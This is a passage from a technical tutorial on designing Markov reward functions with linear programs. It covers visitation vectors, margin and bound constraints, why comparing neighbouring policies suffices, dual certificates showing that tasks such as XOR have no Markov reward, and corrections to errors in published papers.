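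The vector ρ of a deterministic policy π is always a corner of the solution set. Suppose ρ were the average of two other solutions. Neither has negative entries, so both are zero wherever ρ is zero. Their policies therefore take π's action in every state they visit, so the matrix formula gives ρ for both, which contradicts the assumption that they differ from ρ.

When the rewards are known, the standard linear program for solving a Markov decision process finds an optimal policy by maximising R · ρ over this set, which consists of all non-negative ρ that satisfy the flow equations. A linear objective on a bounded set of this shape always reaches its maximum at a corner, which is why some deterministic policy is always optimal. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), working with visits turns the non-convex problem of optimising over policies directly into a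 linear program in ρ.

Every linear program has a partner, its dual, and here the dual searches over state values. It minimises V(s₀) subject to

V(s) ≥ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′), for every s and a,

and both programs have the same optimal value. A vector ρ is therefore optimal under R exactly when some V satisfies these inequalities with V(s₀) = R · ρ. If Alice knows ρ and treats both R and V as unknowns, every condition is still linear. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) use this in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* to describe all the rewards that make a given behaviour optimal. For the grid it takes 36 inequalities and one equation, with the values of the goal and the fire set to 0, in place of comparisons with 262,143 other policies. It permits ties, though, so a reward function that is the same everywhere also passes.

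### The counterpart for trajectories

A trajectory τ of N state-action pairs has a vector of discounted counts,

c(s, a) = Σ γᵗ over the times t < N at which τ takes a in s,

and its return is G(τ) = R · c. There is no matrix to invert. In the example with N = 3, the actions a₁, a₂, a₁ give c = (5/4, 0, 0, ½). The entries of every such vector sum to (1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ), here 7/4. As N grows, this trajectory extended under π₁₂ approaches ρ₁₂, and at N = 3 it is still short by γ³/(1 − γ) = ¼ in total. Averaging the count vectors of many runs is also a way to estimate ρ when the transition probabilities are unknown.

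*Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (2020) uses undiscounted counts to estimate individual rewards when the learner sees only the total reward of each run. These counts lose the order of events. The sequences a₁, a₁, a₂ and a₂, a₁, a₁ both use each action in s₀ once, so their undiscounted counts are identical, but their discounted counts are (1, ¼, ½, 0) and (¼, 1, ½, 0). Alice therefore needs the discount to rank one sequence above the other.

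### Errors that are easy to make

Many authors multiply ρ by 1 − γ so that it sums to 1 and is a probability distribution. Milosevic and Scherf and Kim and colleagues do this, while Abel and colleagues do not. Either convention works if Alice uses it for every policy, although normalising multiplies all the gaps between policies by 1 − γ. Mixing the two can reverse a comparison. With rewards (1, 0, 0, 1), the normalised vector of π₁₂ gives 1 and the unnormalised vector of π₁₁ gives 4/3, so π₁₁ appears better even though it is the worse policy.

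This slip also appears in published work. One discounted program in the survey by Belomestny and colleagues requires the visits to sum to 1, but it uses the flow equations for unnormalised visits, which force the sum to be 1/(1 − γ), or 2 when γ = ½. The survey states the set correctly two subsections later. Karwowski and colleagues include a stray factor of 1 − γ in their formula for recovering a policy from its visits, so the action probabilities in each state would sum to 1 − γ instead of 1.

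Indexing errors are harder to notice. The reward vector and all the visitation vectors must list the state-action pairs in the same order, and each needs |S||A| entries. In their treatment of trajectories, Abel and colleagues give the reward vector length N, the trajectory length, which generally differs from |S||A|. Their pseudocode also refers to state-visitation distributions, but the method needs the state-action version defined in their appendix. State visits alone would give all four policies in the example the same vector.

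The example is a poor test of code because two common bugs leave some of its results unchanged. Its matrix P is symmetric, so forgetting the transpose has no effect. If the code lists pairs by action first and Alice reads them by state first, ρ₁₂ is still (4/3, 0, 0, 2/3), although ρ₁₁ becomes (4/3, 2/3, 0, 0). The variant in which a₂ keeps the agent in s₁ is a better test. In that variant, the correct state visits for π₁₂ are (1, 1), but forgetting the transpose gives (1, 0). Substituting each finished vector back into the flow equations is the safest check, since a wrongly ordered vector can still have the right sum.

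If the visitation vector omits the terminal state, its entries can fail to sum to 1/(1 − γ) even when they are correct. In the grid with γ = 0.9, the full sum is 10, but an agent that reaches the goal in five moves has only 4.10 discounted visits to ordinary cells. The other 5.90 are to the goal, where the agent stays forever with a reward of 0.

Some texts, including a chapter by Belomestny and colleagues, use "visitation distribution" for the long-run share of time spent on each pair, with no discount. *Analysis of On-policy Policy Gradient Methods under the Distribution Mismatch* (2025) proves that the difference from the normalised discounted version vanishes as γ approaches 1. At γ = ½, however, the long-run shares of s₀ and s₁ are ½ each, whereas the normalised discounted visits are 2/3 and 1/3. This difference can change how policies rank. With the reward differences from the checklist,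 g₀ = 0.8 and g₁ = 1, π₁₂ correctly comes out ahead of π₂₁ by 0.4 under the discounted vectors, but behind it under the long-run shares.

Discounts near 1 also cause numerical problems. Adding up the series until at most 1% of the discounted visits are missing takes 7 terms at γ = 0.5, 459 at γ = 0.99 and 4,603 at γ = 0.999. Solving the linear equations directly avoids the long sum, but the matrix gets closer to singular as γ approaches 1, and at γ = 1 it has no inverse. Early events also make up a smaller share of the total. At γ = 0.99, a choice that the agent faces only at the first step has a weight of 1 in a vector that sums to 100. If two policies differ only in that choice and it doesn't affect later states, their normalised vectors differ by 0.01 in two entries, and coarse rounding can make them look identical.

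## Setting up and solving the linear program

Once Alice has a visitation vector for each policy she wants to compare, every comparison in her task is a linear condition on the unknown rewards. She cannot give these conditions to a solver yet, because a linear program cannot include strict inequalities and rewards have no natural scale.

### Why the program needs a margin

Linear programs exclude strict inequalities because a program with them may have no best solution. For example, there is no largest number below 1. If Alice replaces every ">" in her task with "≥", the reward function that is 0 everywhere satisfies all her constraints, since it gives every policy the same value.

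Abel and colleagues avoid this by adding another unknown, ε, and requiring every preferred policy or trajectory to score at least ε higher than those it is preferred to. They then make ε as large as possible. If the largest ε is positive, every strict comparison holds. If it is 0, no Markov reward function realises the task.

Alice could instead fix the size of the gap in advance. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) do this in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, where they fit reward weights to preferences between trajectories. Their program has a fixed ε, an equation for each tie, and a limit on the sum of the weights' absolute values. It has no objective, so any feasible weights will do. Unlike maximising ε, this approach risks choosing a gap too large for the limit, which makes a realisable task look impossible. In the two-state example, Alice can make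 π₁₁ the only optimal policy, but with rewards between −1 and 1 it can't beat every other policy by more than 4/3. With a fixed gap of 2, the program would be infeasible.

### Why the rewards need a bound

Scaling up the rewards scales up every gap by the same factor, so the program is unbounded whenever the task is realisable. The solver would then report that ε has no maximum, and it might not return any rewards.

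Requiring every reward to lie between −1 and 1 solves the problem. The bound excludes no realisable task, because Alice can scale a suitable reward function down until it fits. It also ensures that an optimal solution exists if the task has at least one strict comparison. Zero rewards with ε = 0 are always feasible, and every policy's value lies between −1/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ), so ε is at most 2/(1 − γ). If a task has no strict comparisons, for example because every policy is acceptable, ε appears in no constraint and is still unbounded. Zero rewards realise such a task, so Alice doesn't need a program.

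Algorithm 1 and the appendix programs in the 2021 paper omit the bound. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, include one for the same reason when they restate Ng and Russell's program, and tell users to pick "their favorite positive number".

The choice is harmless, but it does mean that ε has no meaning without the bound. With rewards between 0 and 1, the largest ε is half what it is with rewards between −1 and 1, because adding 1 to every reward and then halving it turns the second kind of reward function into the first. (This assumes that Alice has not fixed the reward of a terminal state at 0, since then the rewards can't all shift together.)

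### The programs for the three task types

For a policy ordering, let ρ and ρ′ be the visitation vectors of two policies π and π′. The unknowns are the |S||A| rewards and ε. The program is to maximise ε subject to

- R · (ρ − ρ′) ≥ ε for every pair in which π ranks above π′;
- R · (ρ − ρ′) = 0 for every pair that ranks equal;
- −1 ≤ R(s, a) ≤ 1 for every state s and action a.

Alice can leave out comparisons that follow from others. If π beats π′ by ε and π′ beats π″ by ε, then π beats π″ by 2ε, so a separate constraint for π and π″ would change nothing.

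The program for a trajectory ordering is the same, with the count vectors c and c′ in place of ρ and ρ′. If τ ranks above τ′, the constraint is R · (c − c′) ≥ ε.

The linear program in the appendix to the 2021 paper reverses an inequality. It maximises ε while requiring the difference between the two returns to be at most ε. Zero rewards satisfy this constraint for every ε ≥ 0, so ε has no upper bound even when the rewards do, and the better trajectory need not have the higher return. Reversing the inequality corrects the program. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues make a similar error in half of their constraints. When a person prefers the second of two trajectories, the first trajectory's return minus the second's should be at most −ε, but they print "≤ ε", which allows the first trajectory's return to exceed the second's by up to ε.

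For a SOAP, the program depends on the kind of realisation. If Alice wants equal realisation, she picks any one good policy as a reference, with visitation vector ρ_ref, and requires

- R · (ρ_ref − ρ) = 0 for every other good policy;
- R · (ρ_ref − ρ′) ≥ ε for every neighbouring policy.

The neighbouring policies, which Abel and colleagues call the fringe, are the bad policies that differ from some good policy in exactly one state. Comparing them with one good policy is enough because the equations give all the good policies the same value. Range realisation has no such equations, so Alice needs R · (ρ − ρ′) ≥ ε for every good policy and every neighbour.

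That can be a long list. In the earlier grid task with two allowed moves in each cell and 512 acceptable policies, a neighbour makes a forbidden move in exactly one cell, so there are 9 × 2 × 2⁸ = 4,608 neighbours and 2,359,296 pairs to compare. She can shorten the list with an idea from *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, which separates good policies from bad ones by a threshold on their value. If the threshold c is another unknown, the constraints are

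- R · ρ ≥ c + ε for every good policy;
- R · ρ′ ≤ c for every neighbour.

The largest ε is the same as before, and there are now 5,120 inequalities.

If Alice is content for the agent to end up with any one of the acceptable policies, she can run the program for one acceptable policy at a time. She can stop at the first positive ε, or try them all and keep the reward function with the largest ε.

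She can also add other linear conditions, such as R(s, a₁) = R(s, a₂) in each state, which makes the rewards depend only on the state. In the two-state example, that condition reduces ε to 0 for any task with a strict comparison. She can't restrict the rewards to a few numbers, such as 0 and 1, because the program would no longer be linear.

### Algorithm 1, line by line

The paper gives pseudocode only for the equal realisation of a SOAP. The fourteen-line algorithm takes the environment and the set of good policies as input, and X denotes the unknown reward vector.

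- *Line 1* builds the fringe. Alice takes each good policy, replaces its action in one state with each of the alternatives, does the same for every other state, and discards any result that is itself good.
- *Lines 2 to 5* compute a visitation vector for every good policy and every policy in the fringe, which the matrix formula does with one set of linear equations per policy.
- *Lines 6 to 8* write the equations. They take the first good policy as the reference and set its value equal to that of each good policy in turn. The first equation compares the reference with itself and has no effect.
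- *Lines 9 to 11* write one inequality for each policy in the fringe, requiring that its value plus ε be at most the value of the reference.
- *Line 12* passes the constraints to a linear programming solver, which maximises ε. This is where the bound on the rewards should be.
- *Lines 13 and 14* return the reward vector if ε is positive and otherwise return ⊥, a symbol that here means "no such reward function".

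The appendix's upper limit on the size of the fringe, |A||Π_G| (the number of actions times the number of good policies), is too low. A policy can change in any of |S| states, with |A| − 1 alternative actions in each, so the correct limit is |S|(|A| − 1) for each good policy. In the grid, a single good policy has 9 × 3 = 27 neighbours, but the printed limit is 4. The corrected limit is still polynomial, so the error does not affect the theorem that depends on it.

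### Why the neighbours are enough

When 512 of the grid's policies are good, 261,632 are bad. The program compares the good policies with only 4,608 of the bad ones, their neighbours, which differ from a good policy in just one state. These comparisons are enough because if every good policy beats every neighbour by at least ε, it also beats every other bad policy by at least ε. The proof turns one policy into another by switching its action in one state at a time.

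The construction starts from a standard result about policy improvement. Suppose that in some state s, taking action a once and then following policy π is at least as good as following π from the start, i.e. Q(π, s, a) ≥ V(π, s). Then changing π to always take a in s does not lower its value in any state.

Let π* be a policy that is optimal from every state under the given rewards. Finite decision processes with γ < 1 always have one. Any policy π can become π* in at most |S| switches, none of which lowers its value. Suppose that taking one step with π* before returning to π were strictly worse than following π in every state where the two policies differ. It would be no better in any other state, and the same would be true of taking any number of steps with π*. So π* itself would have a lower value than π in the states where they differ, which contradicts its optimality. Therefore, at least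 one switch does not lower π's value. After that switch, π differs from π* in one state fewer, and the argument applies again.

The rest of the proof has two steps.

1. *The optimal policy π* is good.* Suppose it were bad, and turn some good policy into π* by safe switches. At some point a switch must lead from a good policy to a bad one. That bad policy is a neighbour, and its value is at least as high as that of the good policy just before it. But the constraints require every good policy to beat every neighbour, so this can't happen.

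2. *Every good policy beats every bad one by at least ε.* Take any bad policy and turn it into π* by safe switches. Since π* is good, the sequence must reach a good policy at some point, and the bad policy just before it is a neighbour. This neighbour is worth at least as much as the bad policy at the start. Every good policy beats the neighbour by at least ε, so it beats the original bad policy by at least ε too.

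The shortcut also doesn't lose any solutions, because neighbours are bad policies and any reward function that realises the task must already satisfy their constraints.

The published proof uses the same argument but requires every switch to be a strict improvement. When several policies are optimal, a series of strict improvements may end at a different optimal policy from the intended one. Allowing switches that leave the value unchanged fixes this.

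The result for a single acceptable policy is older. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020) proves that a policy beats every other policy by ε if and only if it beats by ε every policy that differs from it in only one state. Banihashem and colleagues extend this to target policies that leave some states unvisited. Their guarantee covers every policy that differs from the target in a state the target visits.

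For range realisation, each good policy must be compared with more than its own neighbours. Suppose Alice accepts π₁₁ and π₁₂ in the two-state example, and the rewards are 0.4 for a₁ in s₀, 1 for a₁ in s₁ and 0 for a₂ in both states. The values of π₁₁, π₁₂, π₂₁ and π₂₂ are 1.2, 0.53, 0.67 and 0. π₁₁ beats its bad neighbour π₂₁, and π₁₂ beats its bad neighbour π₂₂. But the bad policy π₂₁ also beats the good policy π₁₂. These two policies differ in both states, so comparing only neighbours misses the failure.

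### Solving the two-state example

Suppose π₁₁ is the only acceptable policy. Its neighbours are π₁₂, which differs from it in s₁, and π₂₁, which differs from it in s₀. Subtracting the visitation vectors gives two constraints on g₀ and g₁, where gᵢ is the reward for a₁ minus the reward for a₂ in sᵢ.

| Neighbour | ρ₁₁ minus the neighbour's vector | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| π₁₂ | (0, 0, 2/3, −2/3) | ⅔ g₁ ≥ ε |
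| π₂₁ | (4/3, −4/3, 0, 0) | 4/3 g₀ ≥ ε |

Since rewards lie between −1 and 1, neither g₀ nor g₁ can exceed 2. The first constraint therefore limits ε to 4/3. To reach that limit, Alice needs g₁ = 2, so in s₁ the reward must be 1 for a₁ and −1 for a₂. The second constraint then requires only that g₀ be at least 1, which leaves infinitely many optimal reward functions. The table shows three of them, with the rewards in the order (s₀, a₁), (s₀, a₂), (s₁, a₁), (s₁, a₂).

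| Rewards | V(π₁₁) | V(π₁₂) | V(π₂₁) | V(π₂₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, −1) | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | −2/3 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 2 | 2/3 | −2/3 | −2 |
| (0, −1, 1, −1) | 2/3 | −2/3 | −2/3 | −2 |

No constraint in the program involves π₂₂, but π₁₁ outperforms it by at least 8/3 in every row, as the neighbour argument guarantees. The solver determines which of these reward functions Alice gets.

If she cares about the other policies, she can describe the task as a policy ordering. Suppose π₁₁ ranks first, π₁₂ and π₂₁ tie for second, and π₂₂ comes last. The tie requires 4/3 g₀ = ⅔ g₁, so g₁ must be twice g₀. These constraints don't reduce the largest ε, which is still 4/3, at g₁ = 2 and g₀ = 1. The rewards in the first row of the table achieve it.

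The range realisation of {π₁₁, π₁₂, π₂₁} needs only one neighbour, π₂₂. The rewards from the earlier example, +1 for a₁ and −1 for a₂, are optimal, again with ε = 4/3.

The state s₁ limits the margin because the agent visits it less, once discounting is taken into account. For any policy π and any policy π′ that differs from it only in state s,

V(π) − V(π′) = d′(s) [V(π, s) − Q(π, s, π′(s))],

where d′(s) is the discounted number of visits that π′ makes to s. Here, choosing a₂ in s₁ costs at most 2 per visit, and there are only 2/3 visits.

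Many solvers only minimise, so Alice would give them −ε as the objective. Unless the user sets other bounds, some also assume that unknowns are non-negative, which would rule out the rewards of −1 in the table. Zhu and colleagues use CVXPY, a Python package that accepts constraints almost as one would write them on paper. Their code for Ng and Russell's program needs only a few lines beyond the definition of the environment.

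### A trajectory example

Suppose Alice cares about the first three steps, and she ranks the action sequence a₁, a₁, a₂ above a₂, a₁, a₁, and that above a₂, a₂, a₂. The count vectors are

- (1, ¼, ½, 0) for a₁, a₁, a₂;
- (¼, 1, ½, 0) for a₂, a₁, a₁;
- (0, 5/4, 0, ½) for a₂, a₂, a₂.

Subtracting each vector from the one above it gives the constraints ¾ g₀ ≥ ε and ¼ g₀ + ½ g₁ ≥ ε. The first limits ε to 3/2. Reaching that value requires g₀ = 2, and the second constraint then requires g₁ = 2. This time there is only one optimal reward function, with 1 for a₁ and −1 for a₂ in both states. The three returns are 1.25, −0.25 and −1.75, so each is 3/2 higher than the next.

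### Checking the result

A positive ε shows that the returned rewards satisfy the constraints Alice entered, which may not be the ones she intended. If a visitation vector is wrong or a neighbour is missing, the linear program can still return rewards that look correct.

To check the solution, the designer should first recompute the value of every policy in the program from the Bellman equations, using the original transition probabilities. Reusing the visitation vectors would hide any mistake in them. The smallest gap among the strict comparisons should equal ε, apart from rounding. For a trajectory ordering, she instead adds up the discounted rewards along each listed trajectory.

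For a SOAP, she should also solve the decision process under the returned rewards to find the best policy. This can catch errors that the first check misses. Suppose she forgets that π₂₁ is a neighbour of π₁₁. The only remaining constraint is ⅔ g₁ ≥ ε, and the largest ε is still 4/3. The solver may return the rewards (−1, 1, 1, −1). Both policies in the program have the values they should, and π₁₁ beats π₁₂ by 4/3. But the forgotten policy π₂₁ has a value of 2, which is higher than π₁₁'s value of −2/3.

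Alice can solve the process with the linear program over state values described earlier, using the returned rewards. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that minimising the sum of V(s) over all states gives the optimal values as the unique solution. Minimising V(s₀) alone gives the correct start-state value but may leave other values too high. A state that the optimal policy avoids can then look as good as the ones it visits, so a policy that Alice derives from these values may not be optimal.

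Approximate methods can also help if an exact calculation follows them. In *Randomization for Faster Exact Optimization of Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, Graur, Sidford and Tu (2026) build exact algorithms from two easier tasks: finding approximately optimal values and evaluating given policies.

Finding one optimal policy doesn't rule out ties. Zhu and colleagues tested their program on a 16 × 16 grid by recovering rewards from a known optimal policy, then solving for the best policy under those rewards. The two policies chose the same action in 94% of the states. The program's constraints make the original policy optimal but permit ties, so in most of the remaining states the original action probably ties with another, or nearly does. For a designer, each such tie means that the agent might choose a bad policy. Alice can look for ties by listing the optimal actions in each state.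 If every policy visits every state, multiplying together the number of optimal actions in each state gives the number of optimal policies. Under equal realisation, this should match the number of good policies.

She can also train an agent on the resulting rewards, as Abel and colleagues did in the grid world, with moves that slipped sideways 35% of the time. Their SOAP contained two very cautious policies, under which the agent avoids the fire by choosing a move that can't lead into it and waiting for a slip to carry it onward. They ran Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, 50 times for 250 episodes each. Under the rewards from Algorithm 1, the agent quickly learned one of the two policies, at least in the states that the learned policy reaches. Under the usual rewards of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it fell slightly short of matching either policy on average. The usual rewards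 make different policies optimal, so this result doesn't mean they are worse. The experiment shows that rewards from the program can be learnable in a small environment, although the constraints don't ensure it.

The last decision is when to count ε as positive. Solvers work with rounded numbers, and common ones accept constraint violations of about 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁷. If a solver reports an ε of 10⁻⁹, the true value could be 0. It could also be positive, because the margin shrinks with the number of discounted visits to the least-visited state. Suppose γ = 0.5 and the agent can't reach some state before step 30. The discounted visits to that state total at most 0.5³⁰/(1 − 0.5), or about 2 × 10⁻⁹. With rewards between −1 and 1, taking the wrong action there lowers the return by at most 4 per visit. So if the task requires a particular action in that state, ε is below 10⁻⁸ even if the task is realisable.

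Alice should set a tolerance well above the solver's rounding error and accept the reward function only if ε exceeds it. Normalising the visitation vectors shrinks every gap, including ε, by a factor of 100 when γ = 0.99. If ε falls between 0 and the tolerance, she can't tell whether a suitable reward function exists. Raising the bound on the rewards from 1 to 1,000 makes a truly positive ε 1,000 times larger, which may lift it above the tolerance. If the transition probabilities and γ are fractions, she can also avoid rounding error by solving the program in exact arithmetic.

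## Why some tasks have no Markov reward, and how the program shows it

A largest ε of 0 means that no Markov reward function realises the task, not that the solver has failed. Loosening the bound on the rewards won't change this. Alice should discard any rewards the solver returns with an ε of 0, because they may all be zero, or look sensible but still give a good policy the same value as a bad one.

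A finding that no Markov reward exists applies only to the given task and environment, including its states, transitions, discount and start state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues suggest treating this result as a sign that the state may not contain enough information for the task.

### Using each action in exactly one state

Suppose Alice wants the agent in the two-state example to use each action in exactly one state, so she accepts π₁₂ and π₂₁ and rejects π₁₁ and π₂₂. Abel and colleagues liken this task to the logical function XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

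Equal realisation requires π₁₂ and π₂₁ to share the highest value, v. The four policies' visitation vectors imply that V(π₁₁) + V(π₂₂) = V(π₁₂) + V(π₂₁) for any reward function, so V(π₁₁) and V(π₂₂) sum to 2v. Neither can exceed v, so both equal v. Any reward function that makes the two good policies optimal therefore makes the two bad ones optimal too.

Range realisation fails too. The policies π₁₂ and π₁₁ differ only in s₁, so π₁₂ has a higher value than π₁₁ only if a₂ earns more than a₁ there. Likewise, π₂₁ has a higher value than π₂₂ only if a₁ earns more than a₂ in s₁. No Markov reward function can meet both conditions, because Alice wants the better action in s₁ to depend on what the agent did in s₀, and a Markov reward cannot depend on that.

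Abel and colleagues use this example to prove their Theorem 4.1, which states that for each of the three kinds of task, there is an environment and a task that no Markov reward function realises. The equal SOAP is also a policy ordering, so the example covers two of the three kinds. For the third, trajectory orderings, Alice ranks the two-step trajectories "a₁, a₂" and "a₂, a₁" above "a₁, a₁" and "a₂, a₂", and the same contradiction follows.

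Their informal explanation is that impossible tasks require separating policies whose values can't vary independently. For example, no Markov reward can rank π₁₁ strictly first and its neighbour π₁₂ strictly last. Then V(π₁₁) would exceed V(π₂₁) and V(π₂₂) would exceed V(π₁₂), so the two sums in the identity could not be equal.

### A quick test with no arithmetic

Alice can spot some impossible SOAPs by comparing the actions in her policies. If a SOAP is realisable in either sense, she can get from any acceptable policy to any other by changing the action in one state at a time, without passing through an unacceptable policy.

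Suppose some reward function realises the task, and let π* be optimal from every state under it. A sequence of safe switches, as in the neighbour argument, turns any acceptable policy into π* without ever lowering its value. Every bad policy is worth less than every acceptable one, so the sequence never reaches a bad policy. All the acceptable policies are therefore connected to π*, and through it to each other. The bad policies must also be connected to each other, because reversing the sign of every reward makes every bad policy worth more than every acceptable one.

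The XOR task fails this test because π₁₂ and π₂₁ differ in both states. A grid task from the 2021 paper, "always move in the same direction", also fails. Its four acceptable policies are always left, always up, always right and always down, so any two of them differ in all nine cells where the agent has a choice.

Whether the task is possible depends on the details of the grid. If moves always succeed and the agent starts in the bottom left corner, the policy that always goes left never leaves the corner. Many other policies behave identically, and rejecting them is enough to make the task impossible. Suppose Alice also accepts every policy that behaves like one of the four. She can then allow any move in the start cell, only "up" in the rest of the left column and only "right" in the rest of the bottom row, with a reward of 0 for allowed moves and −1 for all others. This realises the task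 because Alice can now tell from the agent's cell which way it has been moving. If moves slip 35% of the time, as in the learning experiment, the task becomes impossible again. The policies "always up" and "always right" then both reach all nine cells, so no other policy behaves like either of them, and they are still nine switches apart.

In their blog post, Abel and colleagues avoid this complication by using the task of going all the way around the grid, either clockwise or counterclockwise. The agent visits the same cells under both policies. Whether a clockwise move is right depends on whether the agent was already going clockwise, which can't be determined from its position.

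According to Proposition 4.2 in the paper, some tasks remain impossible even if Alice can choose the transition probabilities along with the rewards, and some remain impossible even if she can choose the discount. The published proof states that XOR is such a task but doesn't work through the cases. The switching test covers them because it doesn't depend on the transitions or the discount. π₁₂ and π₂₁ are two switches apart whatever the actions do.

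The test also shows an error in a later statement of the theorem. Abel and Ho write that every finite environment has a SOAP that no Markov reward function can express. An environment with a single state is a counterexample, because a policy there is just a choice of action, and a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the others realises any SOAP. The statement does hold for every environment with at least two states and two actions, because Alice can accept just two policies that differ in two states.

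A task can pass this test and still have no Markov reward. Suppose the agent cycles through three states whatever it does, with two actions in each, and Alice accepts π₁₁₁, π₂₁₁, π₂₂₁ and π₂₂₂. Each differs from the next in one state, and the four bad policies are connected too. But π₁₁₁ and π₂₂₂ together use every state-action pair once, and so do the bad policies π₁₂₁ and π₂₁₂. The two pairs of policies therefore have the same total value under every reward function, so the good policies can't all have higher value than the bad ones.

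### The certificate of failure

Whenever the largest ε is 0, the dual of the reward-design program gives a short calculation that proves it, much like the one for XOR.

Take range realisation. For every good policy π and bad neighbour β, the program requires R · (ρ_π − ρ_β) ≥ ε. Give each of these comparisons a weight λ(π, β) of at least 0, with all the weights summing to 1, and add the comparisons up in those proportions:

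R · D ≥ ε, where D = Σ λ(π, β)(ρ_π − ρ_β), summing over all the comparisons.

Because every reward lies between −1 and 1, R · D is at most the sum of the absolute values of D's entries. Each choice of weights therefore gives an upper bound on ε. The dual program minimizes this bound, and by the duality theorem of linear programming the minimum equals the largest ε. So the largest ε is 0 exactly when some choice of weights makes D zero.

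Let p(π) be the total weight on comparisons that involve the good policy π, and q(β) the total for the bad policy β. Both sets of totals sum to 1, and D = 0 becomes

Σ p(π) ρ_π = Σ q(β) ρ_β.

In these tasks, some mixture of the good policies' visitation distributions equals a mixture of the bad policies' distributions. Suppose one agent draws a good policy at random with probabilities p and follows it forever, and another does the same with bad policies and probabilities q. Both agents take each action in each state the same expected discounted number of times, so they have the same expected value under every Markov reward function. If every good policy had a higher value than every bad one, the first agent's expected value would be higher, so no Markov reward function can rank all the good policies above all the bad ones.

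For XOR, the certificate is

½ρ₁₂ + ½ρ₂₁ = ½ρ₁₁ + ½ρ₂₂ = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3, 1/3).

The weights need not be equal. In the variant where a₂ keeps the agent in s₁, the certificate is 4/7 ρ₁₂ + 3/7 ρ₂₁ = 3/7 ρ₁₁ + 4/7 ρ₂₂.

The same calculation also gives the size of positive margins. The largest ε is the smallest distance between a mixture of good vectors and a mixture of bad ones, where distance is the sum of the absolute differences between entries. When π₁₁ is the only acceptable policy, the closest mixture of bad vectors is π₁₂'s vector alone, at a distance of 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3, which is the ε the program found earlier.

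For equal realisation, the program also has equations that tie the good policies together. An equation stays true when Alice multiplies it by a negative number, so its weight can have either sign. The certificate then has the form

Σ q(β) ρ_β = Σ w(π) ρ_π,

where the weights q on the neighbours are non-negative and sum to 1. The weights w on the good policies also sum to 1, but some may be negative, which makes the right-hand side an affine combination. The set {π₁₁, π₁₂, π₂₁} fails in this way, because

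ρ₂₂ = −ρ₁₁ + ρ₁₂ + ρ₂₁.

The negative weight means that this isn't a certificate against range realisation, which the set does have.

A certificate for either a policy ordering or a trajectory ordering assigns non-negative weights to the strict comparisons and weights of any sign to the ties, so that the weighted sum of the difference vectors is zero. The simplest case is a loop in the ordering, because giving equal weights to the comparisons in the loop makes their difference vectors cancel in any environment.

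Shuwa Miura's *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* gives the geometric version of the range certificate. A single reward function with a threshold can separate good policies from bad ones if and only if no mixture of the good policies' visitation vectors equals a mixture of the bad policies' vectors. Rewards with several dimensions can separate more tasks. The condition still applies if Alice leaves some policies ungraded, but she then has to include every policy she called bad, because the neighbour shortcut assumes that every policy is either good or bad.

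In the example, the four vectors are the corners of a rectangle, and a reward function with a threshold amounts to a straight line across it. A line can separate any one corner from the other three, or two adjacent corners from the other two. It can't separate π₁₂ and π₂₁ from π₁₁ and π₂₂, because each pair is joined by a diagonal and the two diagonals cross.

### Reading the conflict from the solver

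Solvers usually report a dual variable, or multiplier, for each constraint along with the solution. In the program that maximises ε, these multipliers are the weights of the certificate, although some solvers reverse the sign. If Alice uses the threshold form of the range program, the multipliers on its policy constraints are p and q themselves. In the equal program, the reference policy has no equation, so she must calculate its weight as 1 minus the sum of the weights of the other good policies.

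The comparisons with non-zero weights are the ones in conflict. Deleting all the others would leave ε at 0. Under complementary slackness, a related rule that Boyd and Vandenberghe derive in *Convex Optimization*, a constraint with a non-zero multiplier holds with equality at an optimum. Any rewards that don't rank a bad policy above a good one therefore tie the two policies in each conflicting comparison.

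For the range version of XOR, the solver might return a weight of ½ on "π₁₂ beats π₁₁" and ½ on "π₂₁ beats π₂₂". The difference vectors, (0, 0, −2/3, 2/3) and (0, 0, 2/3, −2/3), cancel, and their non-zero entries show that the conflict is over the choice in s₁. The solver could equally return ½ on "π₁₂ beats π₂₂" and ½ on "π₂₁ beats π₁₁", which conflict over the choice in s₀, or a blend of the two conflicts. A certificate shows one reason the task is impossible, and there may be others. If Alice drops "π₁₂ beats π₁₁", the conflict over s₀ remains, so she should run the program again after each change.

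The list of conflicting policies can be short even in a large task. There is always a range certificate that uses at most |S|(|A| − 1) + 2 policies, because its weights have to satisfy only that many independent linear equations. This bound is four policies in the two-state example and 29 of the 262,144 policies in the grid. The simplex method tends to return short certificates, while interior-point methods often spread the weight over many more comparisons than necessary.

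Alice can check the solver's result by adding up the weighted vectors herself. This check also helps when ε is so small that it could be a rounding error. If the weights and vectors are fractions and the weighted sum is exactly zero, no Markov reward can express the task.

If she requires a fixed gap between policies instead of maximising ε, an impossible task makes the program infeasible. Many solvers then return a Farkas certificate, a set of weights under which the constraints add up to a contradiction such as 0 ≥ 1. According to *Retrieving infeasibility certificates*, from the manual of the commercial solver MOSEK, infeasibility caused by a mistake in the formulation often comes from a few constraints that contradict each other. For the same reason, MOSEK's *Elementary intro to infeasibility* (2018) recommends examining the constraints with non-zero weights.

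With a fixed gap, Alice should also check the weights on the reward bounds. If any are non-zero, the certificate relies on the bounds. The gap may then be too large for the bounds, like the gap of 2 for π₁₁ earlier, and the task may still be realisable.

### How often tasks fail

Abel and colleagues estimated how common impossible tasks are in small environments. For each data point, they drew 200 random SOAPs and checked each for equal and range realisation. By default, the environment had four states, three actions, γ = 0.95 and a randomly chosen transition function, and each SOAP had two policies.

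The experiments varied six factors one at a time: the number of actions, the number of states, the discount, the number of acceptable policies, the randomness of the transitions, and the spread of the SOAP (how much its policies differ). To control the spread, the experiments drew one random policy and made the others from it by flipping a weighted coin in each state to decide whether to change the action.

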